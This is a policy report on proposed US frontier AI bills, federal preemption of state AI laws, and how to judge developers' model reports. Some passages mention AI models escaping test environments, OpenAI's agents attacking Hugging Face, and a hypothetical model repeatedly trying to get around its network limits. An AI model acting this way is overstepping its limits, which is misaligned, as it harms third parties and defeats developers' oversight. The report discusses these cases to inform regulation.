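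The rules can still affect developers, because an agency cannot complete the assessment without information from the company that built the system. CAISI has also agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support AI evaluations during procurement. A developer that wants federal customers may therefore have to provide test results that federal law does not require it to produce for anyone else.

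## What the frontier AI bills in Congress would require

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would replace parts of the voluntary arrangements with law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who evaluates models and whether a developer can release one before the government agrees.

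### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill came from a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

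The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers listed above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
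| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; send summaries of internal-use assessments |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the company's protections are adequate |

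The first two tiers closely resemble the laws in New York and Illinois. The revenue threshold is much lower than the states' $500 million a year. But a developer has to meet both tests to count as large, so a heavily funded start-up with almost no sales would still not have to write a framework. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the Act to a small, efficient model that turned out to be dangerous.

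The bill's list of critical safety incidents is broader than the one in California's SB 53. It includes loss of control of a model and theft of its parameters, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had 72 hours to report the Hugging Face breach, which is hard to classify as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model that had just broken out of its developer's test environment as a reason for supporting the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

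The third tier has no equivalent in the state laws. An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private body with a federal licence. It would have to judge whether a developer's framework was good enough, whereas Illinois's auditor could pass Ingleby, the fictional company with 20 easy tasks. The IVO would see unredacted records, review the company's internal use of its models, and report to the company and the regulator at least every six months. The regulator would also set minimum requirements for all frameworks, which might rule out Ingleby's three-page framework even if the company were too small to need an IVO.

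The IVO would apply a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model brings its users benefits worth $2 billion a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

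On this simple arithmetic, the benefits are 20 times the expected loss, and the model passes. But the attack may harm people who don't benefit from the model. The bill has no formula, so an IVO could give extra weight to very large losses, and two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

A developer could also reject an IVO's recommendations. It would have to explain in writing what it intended to do, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was adequate. The penalties in this part of the bill, up to $1 million a day, would apply to failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or misleading the regulator, but not to truthfully reporting a decision to ignore the recommendations.

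The government could then step in only if the danger were imminent. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend its release, development or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding based on current facts. Orders would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid an order through distillation. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

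The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to produce the evidence. It could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for weeks before a judge reviewed the order.

In return, this procedure would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government again used export controls against Anthropic, as it did in June, and cited such a risk, Anthropic could ask a court to block the action. Officials could probably avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

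ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would give employees no channel for reporting violations. California's law does protect such reporting, at least by safety staff.

### Trahan's revised version

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verification organisations and lets the government block dangerous models.

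The largest change is that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. The July bill's preemption clause was aimed at statutes like those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The new bill has also lost its Republican co-leader, Obernolte. Trahan has said she is still talking to him, but he is not formally on the bill. The loss of preemption may be part of the reason, since he had presented a uniform national standard as one of the original bill's main benefits.

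### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package of AI safety bills, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which independent organisations evaluate advanced models and developers need the government's approval to release them.

MONITOR would make a developer wait to release a model until the government is satisfied, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow the release unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Unclear evidence is therefore more likely to delay a release under MONITOR.

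Hashim and colleagues say that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The release of GPT-5.6 fits that description.

In September Schiff had supported a slightly different idea, independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called this one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and said legislation should require such monitors at every company. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to that, but its monitors would work for the government.

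### The SAFE AI Act

Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy's support makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

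The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also have to write safety frameworks and report incidents, and would face civil penalties for violations.

Two other parts of the draft go well beyond current law. The first would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face is an example of such a third party, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack it. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer was careless. The defences allowed by the draft would determine how much easier it makes such a claim. The provision would fit less well if criminals had told a model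 to attack a hospital, because a user would have intended the attack.

The second deals with the speed of development. The government's testing centre could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on inputs such as computing power. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors without human researchers.

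A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. Suppose the centre told Fellside, the fictional developer from earlier examples, that no new model may complete tasks more than twice as long as its predecessor could. Fellside would not know whether it had broken the limit until it had trained the model, and the result would depend on which tasks the testers chose. If the centre instead let Fellside use at most a fifth of its chips for automated research, an inspector could check the records at any time. The weakness of an input limit is that researchers might find a way to make much faster progress with the same chips.

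Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. A new regulator needs time to hire testers and write standards, as the EU found with its high-risk rules. But the draft could have required developers to report their own assessments sooner, since they already produce these for California.

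### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over information on request, including the model's code and parameters. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

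The bill does not require a model to achieve any particular test result. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests, unless Congress passed another law. Within a year, the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system.

A year later the senators were pressing congressional leaders to vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). They may have been working on a newer text by then, since Gold had reported a few days earlier that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

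The table compares the bills. A dash marks a detail that Hashim and colleagues do not give.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft | Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | — | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers | Developers above 10^26 operations |
| Who assesses | The developer, plus a licensed private verifier for the largest | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Department of Energy |
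| Standard | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | No binding federal safety standards | — | Safety standards set by the government | No result that a model must achieve |
| Who can block a release | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | The government | The government, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | — | — | Civil penalties, plus liability to third parties | At least $1 million a day |
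| Start date | Emergency orders at once; framework and audit after a year; verifier a year after the first licence | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months | Testing programme within 90 days |

### One release under the three bills

Suppose one of the three main bills became law on 1 July 2027. Fellside has trained Tarn 2, the successor to Tarn, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It wants its own engineers to start using the model on 1 March 2029 and plans to release it on 1 June. The company has revenue of $10 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI development in three years.

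In 200 long test tasks, Tarn 2 tries three times to get around the limits on its internet access, although nobody has told it to. Fellside thinks its monitoring would catch such attempts, but the outside evaluators disagree.

Under the **FRONTIER Act**, if the revised version keeps the July procedure, Fellside has an IVO. On 1 May the IVO sends Fellside and the regulator a report recommending stricter controls on the model's network access. Fellside has until 15 May to describe its response. It replies that it will keep its current monitoring, and by 22 May the IVO says this is inadequate. By 31 May, Fellside must send the regulator its own account with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

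Fellside can then release Tarn 2 on 1 June, even though customers may have read about the verifier's objection the day before. The release would break the law if Fellside had promised stricter controls in its own framework. Otherwise, the Commerce Secretary could stop it only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and three failed attempts in a test might not show one.

Under the **MONITOR Act**, the same disagreement would probably delay the release. The government could withhold approval until Fellside added the controls, without having to show that a catastrophe was close. But a rule that applies only to release would still let Fellside's engineers use Tarn 2 from March. This gap is serious because an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

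The **SAFE AI Act** would apply earlier. Its main duties would take effect on 1 January 2029, so government evaluators would test Tarn 2 before the engineers started using it on 1 March. If the model failed a federal standard on containment, Fellside would have to fix it before the engineers could use it. If Tarn 2 passed and later broke into another company's computers on its own, that company could seek compensation from Fellside. If Fellside had started using the model internally in November 2028, the government would have had little more than its emergency powers.

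### Whether the government could do the testing

The SAFE AI Act depends on evaluators whom the government has not yet hired. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a similar proposal from OpenAI, warns that a testing requirement is only as effective as the testing centre's capacity allows. If the evaluators can't keep up, they must either delay releases or approve models they have barely examined.

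The centre had an annual appropriation of $15 million, according to a June document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Spread across ten large developers, that is $1.5 million each, which would pay for few specialists. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

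The best reply is that there are few developers to test. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry that has to start from scratch. This is persuasive if Congress funds the testing before the duty begins. The 18-month delay would help only if hiring started at once.

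### Whether private verifiers would be independent

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts avoid much of that cost by using private verifiers. But under the July bill, the developer chooses its own IVO, which gives the IVO an incentive to be lenient. Only a handful of companies would be very large developers, so an IVO that lost one client might lose a fifth of its income. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and could take their business elsewhere.

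Supporters of private verification expect competition to improve it. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argued that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" can.

The July bill includes safeguards. The regulator would check an IVO's independence and methods before licensing it, and could order extra assessments to test the IVO's findings. The regulator would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

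However, the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That fits poorly with accountability for outcomes, although some protection is probably necessary because few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. With this protection, the main deterrent would be the loss of a licence, possibly after the harm has occurred. The bill would be stronger if the regulator assigned an IVO to each developer, so that developers could not choose the most lenient one.

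### Whether approval would delay useful models

Requiring approval before release would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. If Fellside waited three months for permission, hospitals and power companies would wait just as long for a model that could find weaknesses in their software. Meanwhile, a foreign competitor might release a similar model.

Supporters can reply that the voluntary reviews under the June executive order can already delay a release, and that their criteria are secret. A statute could require the criteria to be published, set a deadline for the decision and let developers appeal. Whether MONITOR would improve on the current system depends heavily on those details. A firm deadline could make reviews quicker and more predictable than they are now, but if the law sets none, a small or cautious regulator could delay a model indefinitely by not deciding.

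The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this drawback because developers don't need permission. But this also means the government may not learn of a serious problem until the model is in use, and it can't recall a model whose parameters people have downloaded.

### Whether licensing would favour the largest companies

A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. If each approval cost $20 million in testing and legal work, that would be 0.2 per cent of Fellside's annual revenue but 20 per cent for a company with annual revenue of $100 million. CSIS notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, which made critics suspect that it wanted to keep out competitors.

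The usual way to spare smaller companies the cost of compliance is to exempt them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the July bill, said that it covered only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models, because it tied coverage to spending on AI. An exemption works for the FRONTIER Act's most expensive duty. It works less well for a licensing system, because a small company can build a dangerous model, and exempting it would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. A regulator could instead charge fees in proportion to revenue, or do the testing for small developers itself.

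There is also some evidence that large developers don't simply want the strictest rules. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A weak federal law might still benefit a large company, but more by limiting what the government could do to it than by keeping out competitors.

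### How far the bills got in 2026

No frontier AI bill had come to a vote of the full House by mid-September, though members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

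The July FRONTIER Act was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further action. In the Senate, John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to introduce a bill on an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that neither these proposals nor Hawley's had a timetable for a vote. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft appeared too late in the year to get much further.

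The frontier AI bills in Congress have very little time left. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by its end lapse. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Newsweek, 31 days after Schiff announced the MONITOR Act. A sponsor who wants to continue must then reintroduce the bill, which gets a new number and starts again in committee, even if a committee approved it in the previous Congress.

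The sponsors can reuse the same text or change it to win new supporters. Democrats will control Congress from January, so new committee chairs will decide which bills get a hearing. The lapse changes little for the SAFE AI Act, because its sponsors had published only a discussion draft and had not yet introduced the bill.

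## Whether federal action can cancel state duties

Federal action could free developers from state duties in three ways:

- Congress could pass a statute that *preempts* state law, meaning that it displaces state rules on the same subject.
- A court could block a state law that violates the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states or compelling companies to speak.
- The government could withhold federal money from states until they repeal a law or stop enforcing it.

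By early December 2026, nobody had used any of them to remove a duty under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

### What Congress has tried

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on most state laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Later proposals would displace fewer state laws.

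| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that restrict AI | The Senate removed it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | Its sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Lapses in January 2027 |
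| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws that protect the public less than the federal one | Needs introducing in the new Congress |

Even the June draft would have reached well beyond the frontier laws, because its definition of "development" included training a model and deciding, before deployment, whether it met safety thresholds. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice as well as what its text regulates. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, a subject reserved for federal regulation. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule about training by rewriting it as a rule about sales.

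Bullock expects the draft would also have overridden Colorado's replacement for its AI Act, parts of Texas's AI law and some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions. The Los Angeles bank might still have had its own duty to assess Winnow, the fictional hiring program, because the draft exempted laws on how organisations use AI.

Trahan calls the approach in her revised bill "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day limit, but a state with a 48-hour limit could keep it. The comparison would be harder if a state allowed 15 days but required reports on more kinds of incident. Someone would then have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall, or compare the two laws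 clause by clause.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt by itself

President Trump did not wait for Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave several agencies work to do:

- The Attorney General had to create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026.
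- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

Under the Constitution, a federal statute, or an agency rule that Congress has authorised, overrides a conflicting state law. An executive order cannot do this by itself, and no statute lets the president cancel state AI laws. The order also directs officials to draft a preemption statute for Congress, which implies that the order alone is not enough.

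JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force changes nothing for developers until a court blocks a state law. It also describes a referral from the Commerce Department as necessary, but the executive order lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not listed.

The FCC instruction is the most relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act because both are largely disclosure laws. But Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as broadcasting and telephone services, so a developer that relied on an FCC rule to ignore SB 53 would take a considerable risk.

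In a proposed policy statement published on 1 July, the FTC argued that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that Act (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would not bind the courts in any case, and the argument applies poorly to the frontier laws because those laws don't specify what answers models must give.

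### What the task force has done

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. In April, the federal government made its first known attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, Colorado's AI Act.

xAI had sued Colorado on 9 April. It argued that the Act compelled speech, was too vague, and regulated work done entirely outside the state, where xAI had no offices, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The Justice Department then asked to join the case with a different argument. It said the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

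Colorado replaced the Act before any court had ruled on these arguments. The law's opponents largely got what they wanted, but no precedent to use against other states. The equal protection argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act anyway, because neither regulates discrimination.

In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department set up another AI task force in November, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement that involves AI.

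No one appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The greatest legal threat to them comes from cases about other disclosure laws.

### Whether a published risk assessment is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court had published no decision by 28 November 2026, ten days after xAI presented its case (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

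The outcome depends heavily on how strict a test the judges apply. xAI wants *strict scrutiny*, which requires a state to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law, and which few laws survive. California wants a lenient test that courts use for factual, uncontroversial information about a product. The trial judge chose an intermediate test.

xAI would confine the lenient test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, warns that this would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief on California's side, told Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that he thought the courts were likely to favour the state.

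A ruling on climate disclosure gives some reason to be less confident. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it held that the state's requirements to report on climate-related financial risk, and on emissions from suppliers and customers, probably violate the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026)).

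If courts applied the same distinction to AI, test scores and incident reports would resemble the emissions figures that California can require. A summary of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe would be more like the financial-risk report. California might then be able to make developers publish evaluation results, but not much of their risk assessments. For example, it might be able to make Fellside, the fictional developer, publish that its model Tarn took over 17 of 50 test networks, but not Fellside's estimate of the attacks that would follow.

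California could reply that SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own product and procedures, and that preventing mass deaths is a more important aim than informing investors. It could also try to keep the assessments but stop requiring their publication. However, reporting to the state instead of the public may not resolve the First Amendment problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social media companies report to the state how their terms define hate speech and disinformation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. Those categories are politically contested, unlike a stolen model or a failed safety test. A duty to run tests and let inspectors see the records would probably be legally safer still, since it regulates conduct more than speech.

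### Whether state laws burden interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts infer from this that states may not burden that trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the *dormant Commerce Clause*. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, uses it to argue against state AI laws. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a direct interest in the outcome.

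The argument is strongest when a state favours local firms or imposes costs on other states that are clearly excessive compared with its own benefits. SB 53 does not obviously do either. It treats all large frontier developers alike, and many of them are based in California. Most of the companies New York regulates are based elsewhere, but its law requires some connection with the state.

The Supreme Court also made these challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Unlike in the slaughterhouse case, no federal statute reserved the subject for federal regulation. A state law that dictated how a developer trained its models everywhere would be more vulnerable to such a challenge than one that requires a framework and a report.

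### Federal money

The December order told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband fund that is not meant for building networks. It also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state that already had such a law could qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

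Congress controls federal spending, so agencies can usually impose only the conditions that a grant's statute allows. The order limits the broadband condition to what federal law permits. A state that lost funding could sue, and its AI law would remain in force in the meantime.

If California signed an agreement with the federal government not to enforce SB 53, the law would still apply to developers. The agreement's terms would determine whether the Attorney General could later sue over violations from that period. A developer that stopped assessing its models would be relying on an agreement that either government might end.

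Colorado gave way to political pressure, but Illinois did not. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### One national rule or fifty

The main argument for a single federal rule is that complying with 50 sets of state requirements would be costly, especially for start-ups. That is a reasonable objection to laws like Colorado's original Act, which applied to many ordinary businesses. It is a weaker objection to the frontier laws, because only three states have them, their texts are very similar, and their heavier duties apply only to large developers.

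A better argument is that one state should not decide matters that affect the whole country. If California enacted the proposed limits on computing power for AI research, it could slow many of the country's leading laboratories, and voters in the other 49 states would have had no say. Federal agencies also have far more staff, money and experience regulating complex technology than any state does. Bullock adds that only the federal government can realistically handle the national security issues.

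Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has not passed a frontier law that could replace them. States have acted faster, and their laws have shaped the federal bills. If Congress blocked the states and then failed to update its own law, the country could be stuck with rules written for the models of 2026. Bullock would accept a compromise in which federal duties replaced only the matching state ones. Floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, would make the rules less uniform but let states keep responding to new risks.

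### What to assume for January 2027

A large frontier developer should assume that SB 53 remains in force and that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January as written. EconoTimes reported that it must register with New York's new oversight office by that day. The bills in Congress lapse two days later, so waiting for them would not be a defence. The December order does not exempt developers either.

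A Ninth Circuit victory for xAI in the training-data case would leave SB 53 in force, because the order xAI is seeking would only stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against xAI. Another developer would have to sue separately to block SB 53. It could cite the ruling, but federal courts in New York would not have to follow it. Nearly eleven months passed between xAI's lawsuit and the November hearing, so a developer that sued in January could easily have to comply throughout 2027.

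### If a federal law replaced the state ones

If Congress blocked state frontier laws for three years and replaced them with only voluntary standards, Ingleby, the fictional company whose framework consists of 20 easy tasks, could stop running those tasks and withdraw the framework. It would no longer have to report critical safety incidents to any state. If Fellside sold Tarn in the EU, it would still have to assess systemic risk there. But its full report would go to the AI Office in Brussels, and Americans might see only a summary.

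Some protection would remain if the federal law left general state laws in force, as the 2026 proposals do. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so it could probably continue. Bullock thinks the greater loss would be the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny.

A strong federal law could require much more of developers than the states do now. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. He also expects Illinois's auditors to compete to give developers the least trouble, because the developers pay them and the state has no explicit power to write detailed audit rules. The July FRONTIER Act would give its regulator powers to address both problems.

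If a federal law cancelled state duties as soon as it was signed but gave developers a year to prepare for its own duties, no US law would require them to assess catastrophic risk during that year. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement applied.

Enforcement would also depend on who ran the Commerce Department. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If the department did little, California and New York could no longer compensate by enforcing their own frontier laws. The June draft partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general seek court orders against developers that broke the federal rules. Under floor preemption, they could also keep enforcing any state duties stronger than the federal ones.

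## How to tell whether a required assessment is any good

A developer can comply fully with California's SB 53 and still learn little about its model. Outsiders judging an assessment usually have two documents, the developer's safety framework and the model report (often called a system card) published with a new model.

### A checklist for model reports

1. Did the developer set its risk thresholds before it tested the model? Look in the version of the framework that was in force when testing began. A word like "severe" is no use as a threshold unless the developer explains what result would count as severe.
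2. Did the testers use the strongest available methods to draw out the model's abilities? The report should describe the exact version they tested, which safeguards they switched off, and what tools and time they gave the model.
3. Does the report give the results and their uncertainty? Look for the number of tasks and runs, an error range, and a comparison such as the scores of human experts.
4. Who checked the results? The report should name any outsiders and explain what access they had, who paid them and who could edit their findings.
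5. Did the result change a decision? A delayed release or an added safeguard is good evidence that it did.
6. Does the assessment cover the developer's own use of the model? Compare the date when staff started using it widely with the date of the tests.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti use a longer checklist, called STREAM, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). STREAM also covers what evidence would show that the developer's conclusion was wrong.

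The table applies the six questions to two fictional reports from earlier examples: Fellside's paragraph on its model Tarn and Ingleby's on a model that completed 18 of 20 dangerous tasks.

| Question | Fellside | Ingleby |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds set in advance? | Yes, three tiers and a limit of 0.5 attacks a year | Yes, 15 tasks |
| Strongest methods? | Yes, better hacking tools and three times as long | No sign of them |
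| Results and uncertainty? | Score and safety margin, but no error range | Score only |
| Who checked? | An outside firm, which the paragraph leaves out | Nobody outside the company |
| Did a decision change? | Yes, Fellside added safeguards before release | No, the company released the model anyway |
| Internal use? | No mention | No mention |

Fellside's report is much better, and it names the findings that would overturn its conclusion. But a reader could easily mistake its figure of 17 networks out of 50 for a precise result.

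The fifth question is often the hardest to answer for real reports. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog group had misread its framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A threshold does little to constrain a developer that can decide what the threshold means after seeing the result.

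A similar argument followed the Hugging Face breach in July. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's internal model seemed to have reached the "Critical" level, at which the company's framework calls for safeguards before development can continue. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer releases a model, so outsiders had no report to check his claim against.

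### How assessments fail

Some tests are too easy to reveal an improvement. OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 model gave a score of 59 per cent on a multiple-choice test about troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as for the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, according to Reed and colleagues. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. Identical scores for successive models are still a warning sign, as is a test format that differs from the one its creators recommend.

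A missing comparison can also hide a problem. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

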